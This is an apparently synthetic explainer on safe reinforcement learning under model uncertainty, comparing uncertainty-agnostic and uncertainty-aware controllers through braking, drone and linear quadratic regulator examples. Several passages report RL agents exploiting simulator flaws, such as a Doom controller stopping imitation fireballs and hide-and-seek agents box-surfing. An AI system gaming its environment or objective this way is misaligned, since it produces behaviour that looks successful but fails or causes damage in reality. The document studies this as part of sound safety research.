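# Safe reinforcement learning under model uncertainty compared with controllers that ignore uncertainty

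## What is an uncertainty-agnostic controller, and why can it be unsafe?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers combine it with the older methods of control theory to produce controllers for robots, vehicles and other machines. The design of nearly all these controllers depends on a model of how the machine will move, such as a set of equations, a physics simulator or a neural network. No model is exact. A controller that keeps a simulated drone clear of a wall may fly the real one into it because the real drone weighs more. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning under model uncertainty try to allow for that error in advance, and they usually compare the result with a controller whose designers treated the model as exact.

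### States, actions and the learning loop

The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the machine at time step t. For a car driving towards a wall, two numbers will do: its distance from the wall and its speed. The action u(t) is whatever the controller commands, here the pressure on the brakes. The dynamics are the rule that turns one state into the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

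The last term, w(t), stands for disturbances the controller does not choose, such as gusts of wind. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, starts from this equation. A policy, or controller, is a rule π that maps the observed state to an action, u(t) = π(x(t)). Reinforcement learning researchers more often write the dynamics as the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that translates between control and reinforcement learning, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note that the two forms are equivalent.

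The designer attaches a reward r(t) to each step, for instance a point for every metre of progress. Learning then runs in a loop. The policy reads the state and applies an action, the system moves to a new state and yields a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. After many rounds the policy should come close to maximising the return, which is the expected sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

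η(π) = E[ r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + … ]

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that still count, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Control engineers tend to minimise a "cost" that is the reward with its sign reversed. In safe reinforcement learning, "cost" usually means a separate number assigned to unsafe behaviour.

Trial and error on real hardware is slow and damages equipment, so roboticists commonly train the policy in a physics simulator first. In model-based reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead learns a model from recorded transitions and trains or plans on its predictions. Either way, much of the policy's experience comes from a simulator or learned model rather than the machine it will run on.

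Safety is defined by limits on states and actions, and the safe set contains the states in which no limit is broken. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a state can meet every limit now even though no action can prevent a later violation. For example, a car 5 m from a wall at 12 m/s has not crashed, but ordinary brakes cannot stop it in time. A viable state is a safe state from which some policy can keep the system safe over the period considered. Which states are viable depends on the dynamics, so an error in the model also misplaces the boundary between viable and non-viable states.

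### Ignorance and chance

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the system, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

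Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give the physical example of a drone that flies in wind and has a mass somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather records can supply probabilities for the wind, but the mass is fixed and unmeasured, and there are no data for estimating how likely each value is. Badings and colleagues therefore require their controller to work for every mass in the interval, and use probabilities only for the wind.

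The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less sharp than these examples suggest. Weather records are finite, so the wind probabilities are estimates that improve with more data. *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* makes this point about wind loads on buildings. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that what counts as reducible also depends on what the designer can change. For example, braking that seems to vary randomly between stops may turn out to depend on tyre temperature, in which case adding a temperature sensor would remove much of the apparent randomness.

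More data also may not help if the chosen type of model cannot represent the system, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate source of error, model inadequacy, which only a more expressive model can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify it as epistemic uncertainty, since knowing the right type of model would remove it. Either way, the danger is that with the wrong type of model, a large data set can produce a narrow error estimate around a wrong prediction.

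### "Agnostic" describes the design

An uncertainty-agnostic controller is computed as if the nominal model or one simulator were exact. The nominal model is the single best estimate of how the system behaves. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as this nominal part plus an unknown part, which an uncertainty-agnostic design sets to zero. The standard method is certainty equivalence, which means fitting a model and then computing the best controller for it as though it were the truth. This works very well under some conditions. An uncertainty-aware controller is designed using an explicit description of how wrong the model may be, such as an interval of masses or a probability distribution over braking strengths.

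Learning alone does not make a controller account for uncertainty. A controller that refits its model every minute is still uncertainty-agnostic if it treats the latest fit as exact.

Nor does the label settle how the controller behaves on the real machine. An agnostic policy still reads the state at every step, and if the drone has drifted left because the model had its mass wrong, the policy sees the drift and pushes right. Control theorists make this precise with input-to-state stability. Schoellig and colleagues count model error as part of the disturbance w and assume that w stays within a bound. A closed loop with this property then satisfies

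distance from target at time t ≤ β(initial distance, t) + σ(largest disturbance so far)

where β fades to zero over time and σ grows with the size of the disturbance. Feedback thus wears away the effect of a bad start and leaves a bounded residue from the model error. The inequality does not settle whether that residue fits inside the safe set. A drone that hovers within 30 cm of its target is fine in an open field and a hazard 20 cm from a window.

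### A car braking before a wall

Suppose a car travels at 12 m/s towards a wall. Its designers estimate that full braking slows it at 6 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 12 m at the estimated deceleration. If the reward favours a short journey, the best policy for the nominal model is to stay at 12 m/s until the car is exactly 12 m from the wall and then brake fully, because under that model braking earlier would only lengthen the journey.

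| True braking | Distance needed to stop | Outcome if braking starts at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 10.3 m | stops 1.7 m short of the wall |
| 6 m/s² | 12.0 m | stops at the wall |
| 5 m/s² | 14.4 m | hits the wall at 4.9 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 18.0 m | hits the wall at 6.9 m/s |

If the error in the estimate is Gaussian, true braking falls below 6 m/s² with probability one half, and the car then hits the wall under the agnostic controller, even though the estimate is unbiased and typically off by only about 17%. The optimum under the nominal model lies right on the safety limit, which leaves no room for braking that is weaker than estimated. An uncertainty-aware designer might instead plan for braking two standard deviations below the estimate, 4 m/s², and have the car start braking at 18 m. The car then hits the wall only if true braking is weaker than 4 m/s², which has a probability of about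 2.3%. The drawback is that the car stops with 6 m of road unused if the estimate was right.

Feedback can correct model error only while the controller still has an action that would correct it, and the first design leaves none. The controller measures distance and speed throughout and detects the shortfall almost at once, but the brakes are already at full force. If it had started braking gently at 18 m, it could have responded to the same measurements by braking harder.

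A fixed margin can make an agnostic design look safer than it is. Suppose the designers keep the nominal model but add an arbitrary 6 m to every braking distance. At 12 m/s, the car again starts braking at 18 m and fails about 2.3% of the time, so testing at that speed would not reveal any difference from the aware controller. At 24 m/s, the margin raises the braking distance from 48 m to 54 m, and the car fails whenever true braking is below 5.33 m/s², about 25% of the time. The aware controller would have started braking at 72 m.

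It also matters whether the standard deviation describes what the designers don't know or real variation in braking. If the designers are unsure how well this car brakes on this road, the probability of one half describes their knowledge, and the car will either stop every time or crash every time. If a few braking tests then confirmed the estimate and cut its standard deviation to 0.25, the two-standard-deviation rule would require only 13.1 m. If braking instead varies from stop to stop by the original standard deviation, the tests would confirm that spread and the car would still need 18 m.

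Badings and colleagues ran a comparable test on their drone in simulation, with almost no wind so as to isolate the effect of the unknown mass. The drone had to reach a position within 12 time steps without exceeding a speed limit. For each starting state, each design method produced a controller and a lower bound on its probability of success. One method allowed for the whole interval of masses, while the baseline assumed the nominal 1 kg. When the true mass was 25% off, the baseline controller succeeded less often than its computed bound from 6% of starting states, while the controller designed for the whole interval never fell below its bound. The 6% measures how often the guarantee failed across starting states, not how often the drone crashed. This result is much milder than the car's one half, as the harm from ignoring uncertainty depends on how close to its limits the task drives the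 machine.

### Why optimisation can make model error worse

In the braking example the model was as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but optimisation can favour optimistic errors. Suppose the car can approach the wall along any of ten lanes. True braking is 6 m/s² on all of them, and the designers have an independent, unbiased estimate for each, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A controller that minimises its planned stopping distance takes the lane with the highest estimate, which is highest only because of its error. The highest of ten such estimates averages about 7.5 m/s², which puts the braking point 9.6 m from the wall when the car needs 12 m. The car stops in time only if all ten estimates are at or below 6 m/s², a chance of 1 in 1,024.

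Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. Write J(θ) for the true expected return of a policy with parameters θ, and Ĵ(θ) for its estimate from a limited sample of simulators. Even when Ĵ is right on average for every single policy,

E[ max Ĵ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

so the winning policy's score is on average too high. They warn that a policy which profits from a simulator's flaws in this way can damage the robot that later runs it.

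A learned model's errors also vary across states, which gives the optimiser more errors to exploit. The model is most accurate near its training data, but training a new policy means querying the model in the states that policy visits, which may be far from that data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data sets, attributes the gap between predicted and real performance to this shift. A low average prediction error does not rule the problem out because, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, minimising that error is a different objective from maximising reward.

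In a well-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever completing a shot. The same movements don't stop the monsters in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such policies usually fail in the actual environment because they visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

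Hand-written simulators have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a hide-and-seek experiment in which simulated players removed ramps from the game by pushing them through a wall at just the right angle. They also "surfed" on boxes, because the simulator let them apply force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) define a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that any model that orders policies differently from reality at all is exploitable on every sufficiently rich set of policies, except in trivial cases where all policies score the same. This holds even among near-optimal policies. But the misranked policies may differ only slightly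 in value, and the optimiser need not choose either of them.

Their second result is more useful to a designer because it bounds how badly the model can misrank two policies. Let δ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any one-step outcome, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one policy's return is higher in the model by more than about δ/(1−γ)², the other policy's return cannot be higher in reality by more than that amount. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 10 out of 100. Relative to the maximum return, the same small model error can matter ten times as much when the horizon is ten times as long.

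Experiments are consistent with this, including some in which exploitation of model errors did not appear. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for a simulated one-legged hopper on short sequences of model predictions. They were surprised to find that its returns under the model and in the true environment were highly correlated, although sequences of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports similarly small gaps between predicted and actual return on a simulated two-link pendulum, and tentatively attributes them to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which is a form of feedback. In both cases, though, the "true" environment was itself a simulator, and the measure was return, which can match the model's prediction almost exactly even if the policy hits a wall once in a few hundred runs.

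## What can a safety guarantee promise when the model is uncertain?

Before anyone can call a controller safe, its designers have to state how much failure they accept, as a constraint on the policy. One collision in a few hundred runs may be tolerable for a toy car but not for a bus. Four constraints recur in the literature, and a policy can satisfy one while violating another.

### Four constraints

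Most reinforcement learning researchers use the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. The designer charges a cost c for unsafe behaviour, for instance 1 for every step outside the safe set, and fixes a budget d. The policy then has to maximise expected reward while keeping

E[ c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + … ] ≤ d

In a constrained MDP, cost has the same mathematical form as reward, which makes the problem convenient to solve. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual algorithm, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit. But the limit applies only to the average cost. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy may have to act at random to reach the limit exactly. Suppose a reckless route earns more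 reward and has a cost of 1, a careful route has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.1. The optimal policy then takes the reckless route in one run out of ten.

A chance constraint limits a probability instead, either at each step or over a whole run of T steps:

P( x(t) is safe ) ≥ 1 − δ, for each t ≤ T

P( x(t) is safe for all t ≤ T ) ≥ 1 − δ

Brunke and colleagues define probabilistic safety as meeting the safety constraints with at least a chosen probability at each time step. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) applies the probability to the whole run, so the constraints must hold at every step together with at least that probability. Its case study is a vertical farm.

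A robust constraint requires safety under every model f in a set F and every disturbance w in a set W:

x(t) is safe for all t ≤ T, for every f in F and every w in W

A worst-case guarantee doesn't use probabilities, so the designer has to put limits on F and W. For example, no drone can withstand arbitrarily strong gusts. Lavaei (2025) warns in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* that real disturbances may exceed the assumed bounds and that worst-case analysis tends to be overly cautious. In one of the paper's case studies, no controller satisfied the robust constraint, but a probabilistic analysis of the same system produced a controller with a stated probability of safety.

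Finally, a designer can require the policy to stay in viable states. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, write the set of these states as

V = { x : some policy gives P( x(t) is safe for all t ≤ T, starting from x ) ≥ 1 − δ }

Control theorists often seek a stronger guarantee, an invariant set that the system never leaves. Because the noise in their systems has no upper limit, Eisele and colleagues cannot guarantee safety forever, so they guarantee it over a finite horizon.

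The car from the braking example, with an estimated deceleration of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², can satisfy one of these constraints while violating the other. If it starts braking at 14.4 m, it stops in time for every deceleration between 5 and 7 m/s² and so satisfies a robust constraint over that interval. But the true deceleration is below 5 m/s² with probability 16%, so the same policy violates a chance constraint with δ = 5%. Braking at 18 m satisfies the chance constraint, with a 2.3% risk of a crash, but would violate a robust constraint that went down to 3 m/s², because the car would then need 24 m to stop.

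Suppose the car starts 29 m from the wall at 12 m/s and never brakes, and the designers check only the first two seconds. In that time it travels 24 m and hits nothing, however good its brakes are. This policy incurs no cost and satisfies the chance and robust constraints over those two seconds, but it leaves the car 5 m from the wall, still moving at 12 m/s, which is not a viable state. Only the viability constraint, with a horizon long enough to include the crash, rules the policy out.

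### Steps and runs

Suppose a drone flies runs of 100 steps and has a 1% chance of being outside the safe set at each step. On average it spends one step per run outside. How many runs contain a violation depends on how the unsafe steps fall:

| How the unsafe steps fall | Average unsafe steps per run | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps of one run in a hundred | 1 | 1% |
| Independently of each other | 1 | 63% |
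| Exactly one in every run, at a random step | 1 | 100% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. All three drones meet a budget of 1 and a step constraint of 1%, but only the drone in the first row meets a run constraint of 5%.

The probability of any failure in a run is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. This union bound holds even if the designer doesn't know how failures at different steps are related. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses it to show that limiting the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative way to limit the probability of any failure in a run. For example, a limit of 0.01% per step guarantees at most a 1% chance of failure in a run of 100 steps. If failures are independent, this limit is barely stricter than necessary. If they cluster in the same runs, it can be up to a hundred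 times stricter than necessary. Model error tends to produce such clusters, because brakes that are weaker than the model predicts, for example, are weak at every step.

A failure probability means little without a time span, because the chance of a violation depends as much on the length of the run as on the probability per step. If failures are independent and each step has a 0.01% chance of one, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps is 63%. A controller running at ten steps per second completes that many steps in 17 minutes.

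### Probability over noise and probability over data

It must also be clear what each percentage refers to. Suppose a drone is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to fail in at most 1% of its runs. The 1% refers to noise that differs from run to run, such as gusts. The 95% refers to the test-flight data used to fit the model and design the controller. Other test flights would have led to a different controller, and for up to 5% of the data sets the designers might have collected, the 1% limit would not hold. The controller they actually built either meets the limit or doesn't, so the 95% is not the probability that this particular controller meets it.

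This matters to anyone who deploys the same controller many times. If a manufacturer installs it in a thousand drones, an unlucky data set affects all of them at once, whereas if each drone learned from its own data, on average at most 50 would exceed the limit.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The expected cost is an average over the starting state and the noise. One δ covers the chance that the error bound on the learned model is wrong, and the other covers the chance that none of the models the algorithm samples is close to the truth. With δ = 0.05, there can be up to a 10% chance that some episode's expected cost exceeds the budget, and the guarantee does not limit the size of the excess.

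Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that in guarantees of this "frequentist" type the true system is fixed and only the data are random. A Bayesian guarantee treats the system itself as uncertain. Lefringhausen and colleagues start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible systems. They update it with measurements and compute one failure probability over everything still unknown, including future noise. This single figure is convenient but merges aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A figure of 5% could mean that every plausible system fails in one run out of twenty, or that one plausible system in twenty fails in every run. The figure also depends on the prior, and Lefringhausen and colleagues assume that the true system is a random draw from the prior they chose.

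### During training and afterwards

A guarantee for the finished policy does not limit how many machines the designers destroy while training it. Safety during training requires every policy that the learner tries on the real machine to meet the constraint. This is harder because the learner has the least data at the beginning and has to visit unfamiliar states to collect more.

The survey by Wachi and colleagues shows that safety guarantees vary greatly with the choice of constraint. Of the 18 algorithms it lists that learn by interacting with the system under a CMDP budget, twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, including many of the best-known methods, such as constrained policy optimization. Five have a guarantee only for the converged policy, and one has a guarantee that also covers training. Of the eight algorithms listed for a much stricter constraint, which allows no violation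 at any step, seven have guarantees that cover training.

When a controller is trained on recorded data or in a simulator, it doesn't operate the real machine until training is over, so the danger begins with the first real run. Eisele and colleagues, who train the safety component of their controller entirely inside a learned model, state that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate in the region where the controller stays.

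### Why every guarantee needs a premise

Suppose engineers want to know where a car should start braking at 16 m/s, but they know only that in tests at 12 m/s it always stopped within 12 m. The data don't rule out brakes that fail completely above 12.1 m/s. For any speed or action the engineers have not tried, some conceivable dynamics fit every measurement so far and end in a crash. So if F contains all conceivable dynamics, no policy that does anything new satisfies a robust constraint. Even guaranteeing that the old test is safe to repeat requires assuming that the brakes have not changed since.

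The engineers can bound the stopping distance at 16 m/s if they assume a limit on how fast it grows with speed. If it grows by at most 3 m for each additional 1 m/s, the car needs no more than 24 m. With true braking of 6 m/s² it needs 21.3 m, so it stops in time. If the engineers instead assume a limit of 2 m, which is the correct rate at 12 m/s but too low at higher speeds, the same valid reasoning gives 20 m and the car hits the wall at 4 m/s.

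Vignola and colleagues make the general point that, without structural assumptions about unknown dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their own proof of safety shows what such assumptions look like. Besides independent Gaussian noise, it needs the following:

- The true dynamics belong to an assumed class. The designer supplies a prior model μ and a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values of the dynamics at two points are related. The difference between the true dynamics and μ must be a function of the type that the kernel generates.
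- The error bound is valid. A number called the norm measures the size and roughness of that difference, and the designer must know a limit B that it does not exceed.
- A safe starting policy exists. At least one policy must keep the expected cost below the budget, with some margin to spare, for every dynamics function that μ and B allow before any training data arrive.

The safety calculation depends directly on the second premise. Vignola and colleagues model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ at every point, and they bound the prediction error by βσ. The multiplier β is B plus a term that grows with the amount of data, so if B is too small, the error band is too narrow in every state.

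Choosing a very large B as a precaution can violate the third premise, because a larger B requires the starting policy to be safe under more possible dynamics. Similarly, engineers who allow for braking as weak as 1 m/s² would need 72 m to stop from 12 m/s, so they would have no safe starting policy on a 50 m road. Vignola and colleagues suggest taking μ from earlier data or a simulator and letting B represent the sim-to-real gap, but someone must still quantify that gap.

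Other methods face the same trade-off between prior knowledge and guarantees. According to the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, model-free reinforcement learning needs almost no prior knowledge but has no intrinsic safety guarantee. Bayesian linear regression can support probabilistic constraints, but only if the designer picks a suitable set of functions to fit.

### Can anyone check the premises?

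Fiedler and colleagues object that, for an important family of methods, nobody knows how to establish the error bound in practice. They study SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by experiment and must never try a setting whose performance falls below a threshold. Its guarantee, like that of Vignola and colleagues, requires an upper limit on a norm. Many formulas for this norm exist, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that gives an upper limit from realistic engineering knowledge, and the general-purpose formulas yield only lower limits when evaluated numerically. As far as they could tell, every existing implementation used a rule of thumb instead, which voids the guarantee.

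They then tested the effect of a wrong limit by running the algorithm 10,000 times, with a permitted failure probability of 1%, on a synthetic function with a norm of 10. No run tried an unsafe setting when the algorithm assumed the correct norm, but 1,338 runs did when it assumed a norm of 2.5. An engineer with a real machine would not know which case applied, and could not safely adjust the limit by trial and error because the first error could cause an accident. A very large limit can leave the algorithm unable to declare any new setting safe.

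One response is to relax the premises or replace them with ones engineers can judge. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant whose safety depends on limits on the measurement noise and on how fast performance changes with the settings. Engineers can at least relate these limits to experience, for example by thinking of the rate of change as metres of stopping distance per unit of speed. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) respond in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that both limits are also unknown, and that estimating the rate of change is about as hard as estimating the norm.

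In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) drop a different assumption, that there is a safe backup controller, which most methods use when their model is too uncertain to approve any action. The paper's algorithm instead collects more data at that point, and the authors prove that the system stays safe during this process. The algorithm still needs a control barrier function, a formula that defines a safe region and limits how quickly the state may approach its edge.

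Another approach is to estimate the bound from data. Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and use a value near the highest of their norms as the bound. In a test on 200 synthetic functions, the bound was too low for only two. Their proof, however, assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. They admit that nobody has access to the true function's distribution, so the method still relies on a guessed one. This is better than guessing the bound itself, because the estimate responds to measurements. The formal guarantee is modest, giving 99% confidence, at the settings they used, that all experiments are safe with a probability of at least 89%.

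Conformal prediction can bound the model's error without using a norm. The designer measures the model's errors on data held back from training and uses a high quantile of them as the bound. With 99 recorded errors, for example, the 95th smallest exceeds the next error with a probability of at least 95%, provided the next error arises in the same way as the recorded ones. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses this method on a model learned from one fixed training set, so the guarantee applies to that particular model. In control, the condition on the next error may not hold, because a new controller visits new states.

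Engineers can also test a controller on sampled scenarios, as Lefringhausen and colleagues do. Each scenario has its own plausible system and noise, and the engineers count the violations. If 299 independent scenarios produce none, they can rule out a failure probability above 1% with 95% confidence. But the scenarios come from the updated prior, so the test can't detect that the prior was wrong. Testing on the real machine would avoid that problem, but it would take 299 runs without a violation to rule out a failure probability above 1%, and nearly 30,000 for 0.01%, all with a controller not yet shown to be safe.

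Checking the model during operation takes fewer runs. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that compares a vehicle's observed motion with the error bounds of its model. When the two disagree, the method stops relying on the guarantee in that region and keeps the vehicle out of it. The controller can therefore react to a false assumption that would otherwise stay hidden, as long as the disagreement shows up while the vehicle is still in a viable state.

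## When is it good enough to ignore model error?

A controller that allows for model error relies on assumptions that are hard to check, and it sacrifices performance when the estimated model is right. Engineers would therefore benefit from knowing how small the error must be before ignoring it does no harm. The clearest answers concern the linear quadratic regulator, a control problem simple enough that theorists can compute the best controller exactly and measure how much worse any other controller performs.

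### The linear quadratic regulator

The dynamics are linear:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, B describes the effect of the action, and w is Gaussian noise. The designer chooses two matrices, Q and R, that put a price on distance from the target state (zero) and on control effort. The controller should minimise the long-run average of

x(t)ᵀ Q x(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t)

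This is "cost" in the control engineer's sense, not the safety sense. If A and B are known, the best policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, the feedback gain, so that u(t) = K x(t). To find K, the designer first solves the Riccati equation for a matrix P:

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

With this policy the state follows x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t) + w(t). When the state is a single number, so is A + BK. If A + BK lies between −1 and 1, deviations die away and the controller is stable. Otherwise they persist or grow, and the average cost is infinite.

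Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use a one-number example with a = 1.05, b = 1, Q = 1 and R = 1000. Left alone, any deviation grows by 5% per step. Effort is expensive, so the best controller corrects deviations gently. For b = 1 and Q = 1, the Riccati equation rearranges to

P² − (R(a² − 1) + 1)P − R = 0

With the true value a = 1.05, this becomes P² − 103.5P − 1000 = 0, and the positive solution is P = 112.4. The gain is −aP/(R + P) = −1.05 × 112.4/1112.4 = −0.106. Each step then multiplies a deviation by 1.05 − 0.106 = 0.944.

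If the designer estimates a as 1.00, about 5% too low, the equation becomes P² − P − 1000 = 0, so P = 32.1 and the gain is −32.1/1032.1 = −0.031. In the model, deviations shrink to 0.969 of their size at each step. On the real system, the factor is 1.05 − 0.031 = 1.019, so deviations double about every 37 steps.

The same calculation for other estimates shows how the damage depends on the error:

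| Estimate of a | Gain | Factor on the true system | Extra average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.031 | 1.019 | infinite |
| 1.01 | −0.042 | 1.008 | infinite |
| 1.02 | −0.056 | 0.994 | 193% |
| 1.03 | −0.072 | 0.978 | 26% |
| 1.04 | −0.089 | 0.961 | 3.9% |
| 1.05 | −0.106 | 0.944 | 0 |
| 1.06 | −0.124 | 0.926 | 2.2% |
| 1.10 | −0.195 | 0.855 | 29% |

An error of 0.01 hardly matters in either direction. An error of 0.05 worsens performance by 29% if the estimate is too high and destabilises the system if it is too low. The system becomes unstable when the estimate falls below about 1.016.

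### Three designs from the same data

Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to design a controller from N experiments on an unknown linear system. All three first fit the unknown parameters θ by least squares. The data also give a confidence region around the fit, which contains the true parameters with a chosen probability once N is large enough. C(K, θ) denotes the average cost of gain K on system θ.

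- Certainty equivalence ignores the region and minimises C(K, θ) at the fitted θ.
- Robust control minimises the worst case over the region. Fujinami and colleagues measure that worst case by how far K falls short of the best gain for each θ, although most robust designs use the cost itself.
- Domain randomization minimises the average of C(K, θ) over systems drawn at random, here from the same region.

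In robotics, domain randomization usually means training one policy across many versions of a simulator, each with different physical parameters, such as masses or friction. The method is popular because it works with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but it does not by itself make the policy safe on a real robot.

Take the estimate of 1.00 again, with a confidence region from 0.94 to 1.06 and b known. The three designs choose these gains:

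| Design | Gain | Extra cost if a = 1.05 | Extra cost if a = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.031 | infinite | 0 |
| Domain randomization | −0.080 | 12% | 49% |
| Robust control | −0.088 | 4% | 62% |

The two uncertainty-aware designs have to stabilise essentially every system in the region, because a gain that fails on any appreciable part of it has infinite worst-case and average cost. If the estimate was right, meeting this requirement raises the cost by about half.

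Sometimes no fixed gain stabilises every system in the region. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with b = 1 in which a is either 1.1 or −1.1. The first case needs a gain between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second needs one between 0.1 and 2.1. A controller with one step of memory, u(t) = −0.21 x(t−1), stabilises both.

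Robust control is also harder to compute. Even for linear systems it needs specialised optimisation, whereas gradient descent works for the other two designs and extends to nonlinear simulators. However, the proofs that gradient descent works for domain randomization still cover far less than what people use it for. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that gradient descent finds the best gain for a fixed sample of systems, provided the systems are similar enough. For the one-number example, its condition would let a vary by only about 10⁻¹⁷. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proved convergence when the algorithm draws new systems at every step, as roboticists usually do, but its proof also requires the systems to be very similar.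 In its experiments, redrawing gave better controllers than a fixed sample for the same amount of computation. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) keeps the system stable and lowers the average cost at every iteration, but its convergence to the best gain depends on an extra condition.

### Squared error against linear error

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) presents a robust design method with a performance guarantee. The method fits a model, bounds the errors in its matrices A and B, and searches for a controller that provably stabilises every system within those bounds. If both errors are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the controller's LQR cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε.

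Two years later, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the extra cost of certainty equivalence is at most a different constant times ε². Halving the model error therefore quarters this bound but only halves the bound for the robust design. The error in a fitted model typically shrinks like 1/√N, so the certainty equivalence bound falls like 1/N and the robust bound like 1/√N.

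The square appears because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. For a one-number system with b = 1 and noise of variance 1, a stable gain k that differs from the best gain k* has an extra cost of exactly

(R + P)(k − k*)² / (1 − (a + k)²)

The error in the gain is roughly proportional to the error in the model, so the numerator grows roughly with the square of the model error. The sudden failure in the table occurs because the denominator goes to zero as the closed-loop factor a + k approaches 1.

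Mania and colleagues stress that their guarantee requires a much smaller ε than that of Dean and colleagues. In the one-number example, with b known, the theorem of Dean and colleagues covers errors in a up to about 0.011, and that of Mania and colleagues covers errors up to roughly 0.0005. Certainty equivalence actually tolerates errors up to 0.034 on the dangerous side, so both theorems are very conservative. An engineer could not calculate either theorem's limit exactly, because both limits depend on the true system.

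Dean and colleagues had already seen both effects in simulation. Their test system has three state variables and is slightly unstable, and control effort is weighted a thousand times more heavily than deviation, the same ratio as in the one-number example. They repeated the data collection and controller design 100 times. With 60 short experiments per data set, certainty equivalence stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it did, it often had a lower cost than the robust design.

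A certainty-equivalent calculation returns a gain even if that gain doesn't work on the real system, whereas a robust calculation finds no solution when the uncertainty is too large. The engineer then knows to collect more data.

An engineer can get a similar warning by designing the gain with certainty equivalence and then testing it against the error bounds. When the estimate of a is 1.00, the modelled factor is 0.969, so the system remains stable if the true value of a is less than 0.031 above the estimate. A confidence region of ±0.06 fails this test, and one of ±0.02 passes. The engineer uses the error bounds to accept or reject the gain, but not to calculate it.

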